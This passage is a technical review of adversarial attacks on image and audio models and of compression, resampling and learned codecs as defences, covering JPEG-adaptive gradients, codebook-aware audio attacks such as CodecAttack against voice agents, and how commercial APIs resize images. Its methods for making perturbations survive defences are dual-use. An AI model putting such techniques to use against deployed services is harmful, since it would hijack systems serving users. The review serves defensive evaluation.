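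The other plausible reason some attacks survive JPEG is how they were optimized. Shi and colleagues ran 2,000 steps, drawing a fresh sample of unsafe images at each one and moving the altered photograph's internal representation in the classifier towards theirs. They combined this with a check on the classifier's verdict. ReasonBreak uses a network trained against four image encoders at once. Both methods favour patterns that work across many examples or models, and such patterns are less likely to depend on exact pixel values. The attacks that JPEG erased were each optimized against the exact output of a single model, for 100 steps in the case of MissClick.

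ReasonBreak may have a further advantage under JPEG. It computes its perturbation in tiles at the input size of a small image encoder, then reassembles them into a high-resolution photograph. If reassembly enlarges the tiles, the pattern's finest detail spans more than one pixel, and more of the pattern falls into coefficients that JPEG stores accurately.

An experiment could separate these causes by attacking one model with two goals or two optimization methods, at the same size limit, and compressing all the images identically. Until such an experiment is done, a paper's JPEG survival figure describes only the attack that paper tested.

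### The dispute over compression as a defence

Researchers began studying JPEG compression as a defense soon after the first attacks on modern image classifiers. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A Study of the Effect of JPG Compression on Adversarial Images*, found that compression often reversed the loss of accuracy from small perturbations, but helped less as the perturbations grew. Das and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, proposed JPEG as a preprocessing step and retrained classifiers on compressed images. The same group's SHIELD system (2018) compressed different blocks of an image at randomly chosen qualities, which made the processing harder for an attacker to predict.

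These proposals relied partly on the fact that rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, removed this obstacle by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For a coefficient c, already divided by its step, the approximation is

$$\mathrm{round}(c) + \left(c - \mathrm{round}(c)\right)^3$$

The approximation's slope is 3(c − round(c))². The checkerboard of ±1 level has c = 0.33. At that value, real rounding has a slope of zero, while the approximation has a slope of about 0.32. The attacker can therefore tell that strengthening this coefficient would help, and can push it past 0.5, where the real encoder keeps it. Other coefficients may reach that point with a smaller change, so the optimization also shifts the perturbation into patterns that JPEG preserves. The straight-through estimator introduced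 earlier is a cruder alternative for rounding steps like this.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, describe Shin and Song's method as bypassing the JPEG defence entirely, and their own tests on ImageNet photographs support this. When images were JPEG-compressed before classification and the attack was adapted to the compression, the classifier ResNet-50 labelled 5.2% of images correctly at a limit of 4 levels and 0.2% at 8 levels. A vision transformer, which divides images into patches as VLMs do, labelled 0.9% and 0.04% correctly.

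Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, placed a visible patch in the view of a simulated robot arm's wrist camera. The patch covered 32×32 pixels of a 224×224 image and could use any colours. It made the robot, which was controlled by the model π0, fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

At JPEG quality 75 or above, the attack still had an ASR of 75% to 100% on two of the four groups of tasks and a lower one on a third. At quality 50 and below, the ASR was 0% to 12% on three groups and levelled off at 16% to 21% on the fourth, which had longer tasks. Even a patch with unrestricted colours can evidently depend on detail that strong compression removes. Tae and Lee compared each result with the robot's normal success rate at the same JPEG quality, so failures caused by compression alone did not count as attack successes. The normal success rate stayed between 71% and 100%.

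Tae and Lee then put JPEG inside the optimization loop. At quality 50, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 28.7%, but still far below the original 99.8%. They conclude that compression is a simple mitigation but not a general defence against attackers who adapt to it.

The 28.7% is best understood as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve. Tae and Lee do not say how they computed gradients through the rounding, or whether they used more than their usual 500 steps for this harder problem. Their attack also had to fit into a small patch, and one patch had to work on every task. Räber and colleagues could alter every pixel and optimize each image separately, which makes it much easier to find patterns that survive compression. The two results are compatible because JPEG rules out some patterns, and how much this weakens an attack depends on how many usable patterns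 remain.

### Learned codecs

JPEG's transform and typical tables date from decades ago. Newer codecs use neural networks, which learn from examples how to compress and reconstruct an image. Räber and colleagues tested several as defences. The training objective for such a codec has the general form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda D - \beta R$$

The first term is the size of the compressed file. D is distortion, the average difference between the reconstruction and the original, and R is realism, which measures how closely the reconstructions as a whole resemble natural images. The weights λ and β set the balance between the three terms. A codec trained only for low distortion tends to blur detail it cannot store, whereas one trained for realism replaces it with plausible invented detail, such as leaf-like texture on a tree.

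The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked images. Higher numbers mean a stronger defence.

| Codec in front of the classifier | Limit of 4 levels | Limit of 8 levels | Limit of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Hyperprior, trained for low distortion | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC, a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
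| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

For each codec, the more realistic version resisted attacks better at every size limit. CRDR and MRIC give the most informative comparisons because one network can produce both versions, with only the realism setting changed. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic reconstructions resist better because they stay close to the images the classifier was trained on, and because the invented detail may cover up what remains of the perturbation.

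Hyperprior, a learned codec, protected the classifier less than JPEG did when attacks were limited to 4 levels, so adding a neural network to the pipeline does not by itself provide protection. At 16 levels, the limit used by most of the attacks on multimodal models described above, the classifier was wrong on more than 90% of images even with the best defence.

The researchers adapted the attack by computing gradients with the straight-through estimator, with a second network trained to imitate the codec, or with the same codec at another realism setting. They also tried an attack that left out the classifier and aimed only to make the codec distort the image as much as possible. Passing gradients directly through the codec and using the imitation network worked best.

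Räber and colleagues argue that the remaining robustness is real and does not come from unhelpful gradients. But their attacks used 10 optimization steps by default, compared with 100 to 2,000 in the attacks on multimodal models, and they applied only one kind of attack to MRIC. Longer or better attacks could lower the accuracy further. They also tested only classifiers, so how much a realistic codec would protect a VLM remains unknown.

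### Attacking an image that is already compressed

In all the tests so far, compression came after the perturbation. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, reversed the order. They compressed an image first and then added a perturbation that reached the classifier without further compression. With C for compression, x for the image, δ for a perturbation added before compression and η for one added afterwards, the two inputs are

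$$C(x+\delta) \quad\text{and}\quad C(x)+\eta$$

Compression can remove δ but never changes η. It also removes some of the detail that the classifier uses to recognize the image, which can reduce the margin between the correct answer and the alternatives. The researchers tested this by varying each of 100 correctly classified images along two directions and recording the classifier's answers. As the JPEG quality fell, the classifier gave the correct answer over a smaller share of the area around each image, and its average margin shrank.

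The order of attack and compression had a large effect in a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The one-step attack FGSM cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%. Compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.9%, whereas attacking images that were already compressed cut it to 8.5%.

The claim that compression amplifies attacks is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the comparison appears to mix perturbation sizes. In Evans and colleagues' results by size limit, the 8.5% accuracy for compressed images is at a limit of 0.06, where FGSM without compression already lowers accuracy to 10.0%. The gap at that limit is 1.6 points. It shrinks from 3.9 points at a limit of 0.02 to 0.7 at 0.08, although the paper's text describes it as growing.

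The default attack settings also differ. On ImageNet, projected gradient descent used a limit of 2 levels and 5 steps on ordinary images, but about 5 levels and 10 steps on compressed ones. The drop in ResNet-50's accuracy from 9.7% on ordinary images to 1.0% on compressed ones therefore cannot be attributed to compression.

Some of the gap that remains at equal limits may be accuracy that compression removes even without an attack. JPEG at quality 25 alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.1% to 66.3%, and the comparisons at equal limits do not subtract such losses. These losses may also contribute to the results on six classifiers trained to resist attacks. With a limit of 8 levels, projected gradient descent left them 4.5 to 8.2 points less accurate when the images had first gone through JPEG. The evidence supports a small effect in the direction that Evans and colleagues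 describe, partly or perhaps wholly due to lost detail.

Their setting arises in practice when an attacker downloads a JPEG photograph, alters the decoded pixels and uploads the result as a PNG to a service that does not compress it again. If the service compresses it, the perturbation has to survive JPEG, and the recovery to 45.9% is the more relevant result.

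## Audio resampling and codecs

Sound files, like images, go through rounding, resampling and often lossy compression. Resampling removes every frequency above a fixed limit, and lossy codecs discard sounds that people are unlikely to hear. An attacker who wants a perturbation to go unnoticed has good reason to hide it among those sounds.

### Sampling rate, channels and 16-bit values

A digital recording is a list of measurements of the sound wave at regular intervals. Video usually has 48,000 measurements, or samples, per second (48 kHz), and many speech models expect 16 kHz. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. Above that limit, a tone produces the same samples as a lower one. At 16 kHz, for example, a 10 kHz tone and a 6 kHz tone agree at every sample n:

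$$\cos\left(2\pi\cdot\frac{10{,}000}{16{,}000}\,n\right)=\cos\left(2\pi\cdot\frac{6{,}000}{16{,}000}\,n\right)$$

The two angles add up to a whole number of turns, so their cosines are equal. Resampling software normally prevents this by filtering out everything above the new limit before lowering the rate. Without the filter, the 10 kHz tone would reappear at 6 kHz. This is the audio form of the aliasing that occurs when software shrinks images.

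Resampling to 16 kHz therefore removes everything above 8 kHz, however loud it is. The table shows the effect on a perturbation with energy spread evenly over all frequencies in a 48 kHz file.

| Sampling rate | Highest frequency | Typical use | Perturbation energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 kHz | 24 kHz | video | 100% |
| 24 kHz | 12 kHz | some neural codecs and voice services | 50% |
| 16 kHz | 8 kHz | many speech models | 33% |
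| 8 kHz | 4 kHz | telephone calls | 17% |

Raising the rate again does not restore the lost frequencies. A phone call converted to 16 kHz still contains nothing above 4 kHz.

Rounding to 16 bits matters much less. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, one 16-bit step is 1/32,768, so a perturbation limited to 0.01 can be as large as about 328 steps. Mixing to one channel has a larger effect. If an attacker alters only one stereo channel, averaging the channels halves the perturbation's amplitude, a loss of 6 decibels.

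Many telephone systems use the G.711 codec, which stores each sample in 8 bits and uses larger steps for louder sounds. In its μ-law version, one step spans 8 steps of 16-bit audio in near silence and 1,024 in the loudest passages. A change of 328 there is less than half a G.711 step. Rounding deletes some of these changes and enlarges others, so the average change survives with a lot of added noise, as with small changes to resized pixels. If the recording has already been through the same version of G.711, rounding removes the change completely, much as it does in a recompressed JPEG.

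### How codecs choose what to discard

MP3 and AAC, and Opus at higher bitrates, work much like JPEG, but on short stretches of sound instead of blocks of pixels. An audio encoder also adjusts its step sizes as the sound changes, using a psychoacoustic model, a set of rules about what people can hear. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so for each frequency band the model estimates the masking threshold M, the most noise power that listeners would not notice.

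In simplified form, rounding with step Δ adds noise of power Δ²/12, as it did for pixels, so the largest step that stays inaudible is

$$\Delta = \sqrt{12M} \approx 3.5\sqrt{M}$$

If an attacker keeps the perturbation below the same threshold, its typical amplitude in the band is at most √M. A coefficient must exceed half a step, about 1.7√M, to avoid being rounded to zero, so the encoder deletes the perturbation where the original recording has almost no energy. The codec is thus most likely to remove a perturbation that is inaudible according to its own model of hearing. Where the original sound is stronger, part of the perturbation can survive by pushing coefficients over a rounding boundary.

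Lossy compression removes the most from high frequencies, because speech and music usually have less energy there and people hear the highest frequencies poorly. An encoder short of bits often stores nothing in the top bands. Uncompressed 16 kHz mono audio takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps), or 16 bits per sample. At 24 kbps, the encoder has an average of 1.5 bits per sample, so it may have to discard audible sound as well.

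Neural codecs learn what to keep from examples. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, describe the method that many of them share, residual vector quantization. An encoder network turns a short stretch of sound into a vector r₁. The codec replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, and then approximates the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on:

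$$q_k = \arg\min_{e\in C_k}\lVert r_k - e\rVert, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

A decoder network generates a new waveform from the sum of the chosen codebook entries. The widely used codec EnCodec chooses one entry from each codebook 75 times per second. Each choice takes 10 bits, so each codebook adds 0.75 kbps and six codebooks take 4.5 kbps.

### Codecs against attacks that ignore them

Researchers proposed compression as a defence for speech recognition, as they had for image classification. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues tested it against the fast gradient sign method in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020). They attacked the recognizer's input features, a table of energies by time and frequency, so they had to convert the altered features back into sound before compressing it. The character error rate measures the mistakes in a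 transcript relative to its length.

| Input to the recognizer | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Clean speech | 17.8% |
| Attacked features | 70.5% |
| Attacked features converted to sound | 62.2% |
| The same sound after MP3 at 24 kbps | 57.4% |

MP3 accounts for only 4.8 of the 13.1 points of improvement, and the conversion to sound accounts for the rest. Andronic and colleagues did not try to make the perturbation inaudible, which probably made it harder for MP3 to remove.

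Their control experiment suggests that MP3 weakened the attack more than the 4.8-point difference shows, because compression also causes recognition errors that offset some of the benefit. When they added ordinary noise to clean speech and compressed the result, MP3 made recognition worse at every noise level. With faint white noise, 30 decibels below the speech, compression raised the error rate from 19.1% to 29.1%.

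*WaveGuard* (2021) uses such fragility to detect attacks instead of undoing them. It transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) lists coarser rounding, downsampling and filtering among WaveGuard's transformations, and reports that WaveGuard had high success rates in detecting examples from four attacks. Detection is easier than repair because the transformation has to change the attacked transcript but doesn't have to recover the true one. It must still leave transcripts of ordinary speech nearly unchanged to avoid false alarms.

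The strongest result for codecs as a defence of audio language models is in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025). They optimized a four-second noise to make the open model Qwen2-Audio output the phrase "Hey Qwen". They tested both the original file and a phone recording of it played through a laptop speaker. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's output matched the phrase.

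| Processing before the model | ASR, original file | ASR, phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that EnCodec was the most effective of these defences. The percentages are shares of ten outputs sampled for a single optimized noise and target phrase. The 50% for EnCodec means that the model gave the phrase in five of the ten outputs, and it does not estimate the share of such attacks that would survive.

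Lost high frequencies probably don't fully explain the sampling-rate results. The attack failed when the rate was raised by a factor of 1.4, which removes no frequencies. The model may have read the resampled values as if they were still at 16 kHz, which would have slowed the sound and lowered its pitch.

Sadasivan and colleagues did not include any of these defences in the optimization, and they expect that attackers who know about a defence could adapt to it. Their over-the-air tests suggest the same. The noise worked every time through the speaker and phone when they optimized it with random time shifts, added noise and missing frequency bands (a use of expectation over transformation), and never when they optimized it without random changes.

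### Testing neural codecs with stronger attacks

Prescott and colleagues tested whether the protection from neural codecs holds up when the attacker accounts for them. They attacked two speech recognizers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0, using recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech. The attacks aimed only to cause errors, not to produce a chosen phrase. The table gives Whisper's word error rate, which was 5.3% on clean speech. Higher rates mean the attack did more damage.

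| Codec in front of Whisper | Attack ignores the codec, limit 0.001 | Attack uses straight-through gradients, limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | not applicable |
| MP3, 8 kbps | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus, 4.5 kbps | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, 4.5 kbps | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, 4.5 kbps | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 4.4 kbps | 8.9% | 7.0% |

When the attack was not designed around the codecs, all three neural codecs protected Whisper better than MP3 or Opus did. For wav2vec 2.0, the attack alone raised the word error rate to 10.1%, and MP3 and Opus raised it further, to 17.5% and 16.7%, because the harm from degrading the speech outweighed the benefit of degrading the perturbation. Prescott and colleagues ran MP3 and Opus at very low bitrates to come close to the neural codecs' rates.

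The even stronger protection that neural codecs seem to provide in the last column is doubtful. An attacker with a limit of 0.005 can reuse any perturbation found under a limit of 0.001, so the best possible attack cannot do less damage at the larger limit. But the measured damage was lower at 0.005 for all three neural codecs. The attack used 500 of the 1,000 recordings, but a smaller sample is unlikely to explain such a consistent drop. It is more likely that the optimization was failing.

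The straight-through estimator is a tolerable approximation for MP3, where the attack worked well. A neural codec generates a new waveform from its codebook choices, and the estimator gives the attacker no information about how to change those choices. Prescott and colleagues therefore replaced the choice of a single entry with a weighted blend of all entries, used only when computing gradients. The weight of entry j is

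$$w_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp\left(-\lVert r-e_\ell\rVert^2/\tau\right)}$$

Nearer entries get more weight, and as τ shrinks, the blend approaches the codec's real choice. The attacker can therefore tell which direction to move r to bring a different entry closer. The final result was always measured with the real codec.

This attack made much more progress on its objective and generally produced the highest error rates of the three attacks at a limit of 0.005. Against the attack that ignored the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks often gave the lowest error rate, because few codebooks damage the speech and many preserve the perturbation. The new attack largely removed that advantage, so a service that chose its codec setting from the first experiment would have relied on a benefit that existed only against attackers who ignored the codec.

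Prescott and colleagues caution that even the new attack is not the worst case, because they used one fixed schedule for τ. They also tested only untargeted attacks on two fairly small speech recognizers. The dispute resembles the one over JPEG as a defence, but here the usual method for testing a rounding step can also make a neural codec appear stronger than it is.

### Perturbing what a codec keeps

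As early as 2018, Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* used the straight-through estimator to build targeted attacks on speech recognition that survived MP3 compression. These attacks needed about 15 decibels more distortion than the paper's least noticeable ones, or about 5.6 times the amplitude.

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (May 2026), Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues introduced CodecAttack, which alters the internal description of a recording that EnCodec's encoder produces, rather than the waveform, and lets the decoder turn it back into sound. The decoder mostly produces the kinds of sound that codecs are built to preserve, so the perturbation takes a form that compression tends to keep. They also simulate Opus compression at randomly chosen bitrates during the optimization, using expectation over transformation and the straight-through estimator.

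This attack requires the target model's weights but no changes to the model or its software. A perturbation built for one model did not work on the other two tested. The experiments show that lossy compression does not reliably stop an attacker who has a copy of the model, but not that commercial voice services, whose weights are private, are vulnerable in the same way.

Roh and colleagues attacked three open models in three simulated settings: a bank's voice agent, an automated job interviewer, and classifiers that check whether music is AI-generated or matches copyrighted work. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's chosen text appeared word for word in the output. The table gives the attack success rate after Opus compression at 128 kbps.

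| Task | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking calls | 88% | 82% | 48% |
| Interviews in English | 88% | 84% | 36% |
| Interviews in Mandarin | 29.2% | 20.8% | 25% |
| Music, AI detection | 100% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Music, copyright | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reported average ASR on Opus at moderate bitrates is 85.5%, which apparently leaves out the Mandarin interviews. The table averages about 85% without that row and 73% with it. ASR varies widely across the table, since the music classifiers had to output only a short verdict, while the banking targets included exact PINs and policy sentences.

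The comparison was an ordinary waveform attack with the same training on Opus and a similar ratio of sound to distortion. It was tested only on Qwen2-Audio with the 50 banking recordings.

| Opus bitrate | CodecAttack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |

Roh and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the perturbation is applied to the codec's internal representation or to the waveform. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, because the waveform attack may have been weak before any compression. If compression were its main obstacle, its ASR should have risen as compression became lighter, but it hardly changed from 64 to 192 kbps. They do not report the waveform attack's ASR on uncompressed audio, so its survival rate is unknown. CodecAttack's ASR was also 88% on uncompressed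 audio, so Opus at 128 kbps had essentially no effect on its success.

The frequency analysis leaves a similar question open. CodecAttack put 88.4% of its perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, and the waveform attack put 70.1% there. Within each band, Opus preserved the two perturbations about equally well. But even if Opus deleted everything above 4 kHz, the waveform perturbation would end up only about 1 decibel weaker than CodecAttack's. That difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points. The waveform attack may have depended heavily on the high frequencies it lost, or it may have been harder to optimize.

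On the music detection task with Qwen2-Audio, CodecAttack needed training on several bitrates to succeed after low-bitrate compression. A version optimized without any compression succeeded on all 40 uncompressed recordings but on none after Opus compression at 32 kbps or below, even though it also worked in the codec's internal representation. With training on several bitrates, the attack success rate was 17.5% at 16 kbps and 60% at 32 kbps.

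The attack also worked on codecs it had not been trained on, though less consistently. After MP3 at 128 kbps, the ASR was within 10 points of the Opus result for every model and task. After AAC at the same bitrate, it was 65% to 89% on music, but at most 2% on the banking calls for two of the three models. Qwen2.5-Omni still gave the attacker's text for 66% of those calls. Roh and colleagues suggest that AAC preserves the perturbation in music because loud bass masks it, and that speech masks it less.

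The version of the attack built with the codec Mimi instead of EnCodec had an ASR of 36.8% both on uncompressed audio and after Opus compression at 128 kbps. Its survival rate was therefore 100%, even though it failed most of the time.

Perturbations made to survive compression were easier to hear. In the altered banking calls, the distortion had about a quarter of the power of the speech. The calls scored about 1.7 on PESQ, a standard quality measure on which an unaltered recording scores 4.64, although the speech was still easy to understand according to another measure. In the copyright task, the distortion was on average as strong as the music. Roh and colleagues think a casual listener would not find the music obviously corrupted, but they support this with automatic measures, not a listening test.

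Their compression tests covered Opus, MP3 and AAC, but did not pass the finished sound through EnCodec. The optimization also skips EnCodec's codebook step. It is therefore still unknown whether a targeted attack can survive EnCodec at 12 kbps or below, where the attack built by Sadasivan and colleagues always failed. Experiments by Prescott and colleagues suggest that attackers who account for the codebooks would recover at least some of the lost success rate.

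### What services document about incoming audio

Google's description of how Gemini handles sound is ambiguous. Google's *Audio understanding* currently lists "Downsampled to 16 Kbps" under "Resolution", while the Google page for the generateContent interface, as it stood in June 2026, used the phrase "16 Kbps data resolution". Both also state that Gemini combines several channels into one.

Taken literally, 16 kbps is a bitrate. At a 16 kHz sampling rate, that averages one bit per sample, which would require heavy lossy compression. But "downsampled" normally refers to the sampling rate, and 16 kHz audio with 16-bit samples takes 256 kbps. A developer on Google's forum, in *Gemini downsamples audio files to a 16 Kbps bitrate?*, doubted the literal reading and wondered whether the phrase meant the sampling rate or the 16-bit sample size.

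Google's *Live API capabilities guide* supports the sampling-rate reading. It specifies uncompressed 16-bit audio with a native input rate of 16 kHz and states that the service resamples other rates. But the guide describes the interface for real-time conversations, so it does not settle how Gemini treats uploaded files. Which reading is correct matters for measurement, because resampling to 16 kHz would leave an attack optimized at that rate nearly intact, whereas in experiments by Roh and colleagues, Opus at 16 kbps cut the banking attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 88% to 10%.

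Gemini accepts thirteen audio formats, including WAV, FLAC, MP3, AAC, Opus and both versions of G.711. An experimenter can avoid adding lossy compression before the upload by using WAV or FLAC, but an attacker who sends audio through a messaging app may not have that choice.

OpenAI is more specific about the formats its voice models accept. It opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026 with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The model accepts 16-bit mono audio at 24 kHz (the default) or 16 kHz, and G.711 audio at 8 kHz. Developers have to resample anything else in their own software. An attack optimized on 48 kHz audio therefore passes through a resampler that the tester or app developer chose, so two apps built on the same model can give different results.

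The WebSocket connection carries uncompressed audio directly, but OpenAI recommends WebRTC, a standard for live calls in browsers and apps that typically compresses sound with Opus. A test that sends uncompressed audio over a WebSocket may skip a codec that users' speech goes through.

OpenAI's older Realtime API accepts uncompressed audio only at 24 kHz, and it also accepts G.711. According to its reference documentation, OpenAI offers optional noise reduction, with adjustable strength, that filters the audio before the model receives it. Sadasivan and colleagues used a different noise-reduction program. At full strength it stopped their phone recording from working, but at 75% it had no effect. An attack success rate reported for a voice service is hard to interpret without knowing the noise-reduction setting.

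## What commercial APIs and screenshot agents do to an image

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules exact enough to calculate the size at which their models receive a given image. Google publishes only a token budget for its Gemini models, and none of the three companies names its resampling kernel. An evaluator can therefore predict some differences between two services but has to infer the rest from the models' answers. Agents that read screenshots add further steps, because the image is first captured from a web page or desktop.

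### The published rules

The table gives the default behaviour described in OpenAI's guide to image inputs and Google's *Media resolution* as of October 2026, and in Anthropic's *Vision* and *Coordinates and bounding boxes* as of November 2026. The companies do not date these pages.

| Models | Default rule | Unit for counting tokens | Page as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 family | keep the original size up to 65,535 pixels a side; reject above 30,000 patches | 32-pixel patches | October 2026 |
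| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | shrink to at most 6,000 pixels a side and 10,000 patches | 32-pixel patches | October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 family | shrink to at most 2,048 pixels a side and 2,500 patches | 32-pixel patches | October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini | shrink to at most 2,048 pixels a side and 6,144 patches | 32-pixel patches | October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | fit into a 2,048-pixel square, then shrink the shorter side to 768 | 512-pixel tiles | October 2026 |
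| Anthropic: Claude 4.7 and later (high-resolution tier) | shrink to at most 2,576 pixels a side and 4,784 tokens; pad to multiples of 28 | 28-pixel patches | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: other Claude models (standard tier) | shrink to at most 1,568 pixels a side and 1,568 tokens; pad to multiples of 28 | 28-pixel patches | November 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 3 and 4 | about 1,120 tokens per image; no pixel size given | not stated | October 2026 |

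Developers using OpenAI's API can override the default with a "detail" setting of low, high or, on newer models, original, but its effect varies by model. On GPT-6 Astra, low detail shrinks an image to fit a 512-pixel square. On GPT-5.4, low detail allows more patches than high detail, so a 2,048-pixel square image keeps its size at low detail but shrinks to 1,600 pixels a side at high detail. The default also varies, matching high detail on GPT-5.4 and original detail on GPT-5.5.

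OpenAI's sizing table has no row for GPT-6.2 Astra or for gpt-6.1-sol, which appears in the examples in OpenAI's computer-use guide. An evaluator therefore can't assume that either model follows GPT-6 Astra's rule. Anthropic defines its high-resolution tier to include every model after Claude 4.7, which covers its current models.

Claude's software counts one visual token for each 28-pixel patch, so an image of width w and height h costs

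$$\left\lceil \frac{w}{28}\right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{h}{28}\right\rceil$$

tokens. If that exceeds the budget, the software shrinks the image even when both sides are within the pixel limit. Anthropic gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels. Both sides are under the standard tier's 1,568, but the page would cost 2,145 tokens, so it shrinks to 924×1307. The software then pads every image on the right and bottom edges up to the next multiple of 28. This padding never moves the picture's top-left corner, so it does not shift a perturbation relative to the patch borders.

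OpenAI's 32-pixel patches may also extend past the edge of the image, but the company does not describe how it fills the extra space.

Google lets developers choose about 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image, but does not publish the patch size needed to convert tokens to pixels. If each Gemini token covered a 32-pixel square, as at OpenAI, the default budget of about 1,120 tokens would hold about 1.15 million pixels, and a 1920×1080 screenshot would shrink to roughly 1,400×800.

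An application may change an image to meet an upload limit before any of these rules apply. Anthropic accepts up to 10 MB per image on its own API but 5 MB on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude. PNG compresses noise-like perturbations poorly, so an attacked screenshot is a larger file than a clean one, and an application may convert it to JPEG to stay under the limit. Anthropic mentions JPEG as a way to reduce delays, but warns that repeated compression can harm the model's performance. The same Claude model could therefore receive a PNG from one application and a JPEG from another.

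### One file at several sizes

The table applies the rules to three image files. For GPT-4o it shows high detail, which follows the same rule as the default.

| File | Claude, standard tier | Claude, high-resolution tier | GPT-4o, high detail | GPT-6 Astra, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024 | same size, padded to 1036×1036 | same size, padded to 1036×1036 | 768×768 | same size |
| 1920×1080 | 1456×819, padded to 1456×840 | same size, padded to 1932×1092 | 1365×768 | same size |
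| 3840×2160 | 1456×819, padded to 1456×840 | 2576×1449, padded to 2576×1456 | 1365×768 | same size |

At full size, the 1920×1080 file would take 69×39 = 2,691 tokens on Claude, over the standard tier's limit of 1,568. At 1456×819 it takes 52×30 = 1,560, and one more pixel of width would add a 53rd column of patches and exceed the limit. For GPT-4o, the file already fits within the 2,048-pixel square, so only the limit on the shorter side applies. Scaling the height from 1,080 to 768 pixels reduces the width to 1,365. For GPT-6 Astra, the file takes 60×34 = 2,040 patches and is not resized.

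GPT-4o therefore receives about half the pixels of the 1920×1080 file, and Claude's standard tier receives about 58%. By the linear resizing argument, changes along at least 49% of the file's independent directions cannot affect GPT-4o, and changes along at least 42% cannot affect Claude's standard tier. Resizing removes nothing for the other two.

The difference is large for fine patterns, such as vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between +8 and −8 levels. If both companies use an antialiased bilinear kernel, these stripes would reach Claude's standard tier at no more than about ±2.8 levels and GPT-4o at no more than ±2.1, and in places they would cancel completely. The high-resolution Claude tier and GPT-6 Astra would receive the full ±8. Other kernels would change the numbers.

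Differences in attack success rates between models can thus be partly due to how their images are resized. If an attack on 1920×1080 screenshots relies on fine detail, Claude Haiku 4.5 (standard tier) may look safer than Claude Opus 5.5 (high-resolution tier) merely because of the resizing.

The same problem affects comparisons between generations of one model. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said the model accepted more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models and resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.6. Comparing Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on large perturbed images would not separate the effects of these two changes, which probably push the attack's success in opposite directions.

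The transfer attacks in *Steal the Patch Size*, described earlier, suggest how much image processing can matter. Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built all their perturbations on the same three open encoders. The ASR on GPT-4o was 82 points higher than on Claude 3.7 when the perturbations favoured GPT-4o's processing, and 44 points higher when they favoured Claude's. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable in their tests of two earlier attack methods, SSA-CWA (42.3% against 9.1%) and AnyAttack (36.3% against 7.8%). Resizing therefore explains at most part of the difference. GPT-4o's image encoder may resemble the three open encoders more closely than Claude's does.

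### What the companies leave out

No page specifies the kernel or whether the resize uses antialiasing. Anthropic publishes code for calculating the new dimensions and suggests Pillow to developers who want to resize images themselves, but its example doesn't specify a kernel, and its servers may use other software. Two resized copies of an image can have the right dimensions and still differ by several levels per pixel, as the earlier comparison of libraries showed.

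Whether and how commercial APIs re-encode images is also unclear. Anthropic mentions that its servers perform "format conversion, and orientation correction", but doesn't name the formats or say whether the conversion loses information. OpenAI and Google do not describe any re-encoding, but they may still do it. If an image is inside a PDF, Anthropic's servers turn each page of the PDF into a picture at dimensions the developer cannot control.

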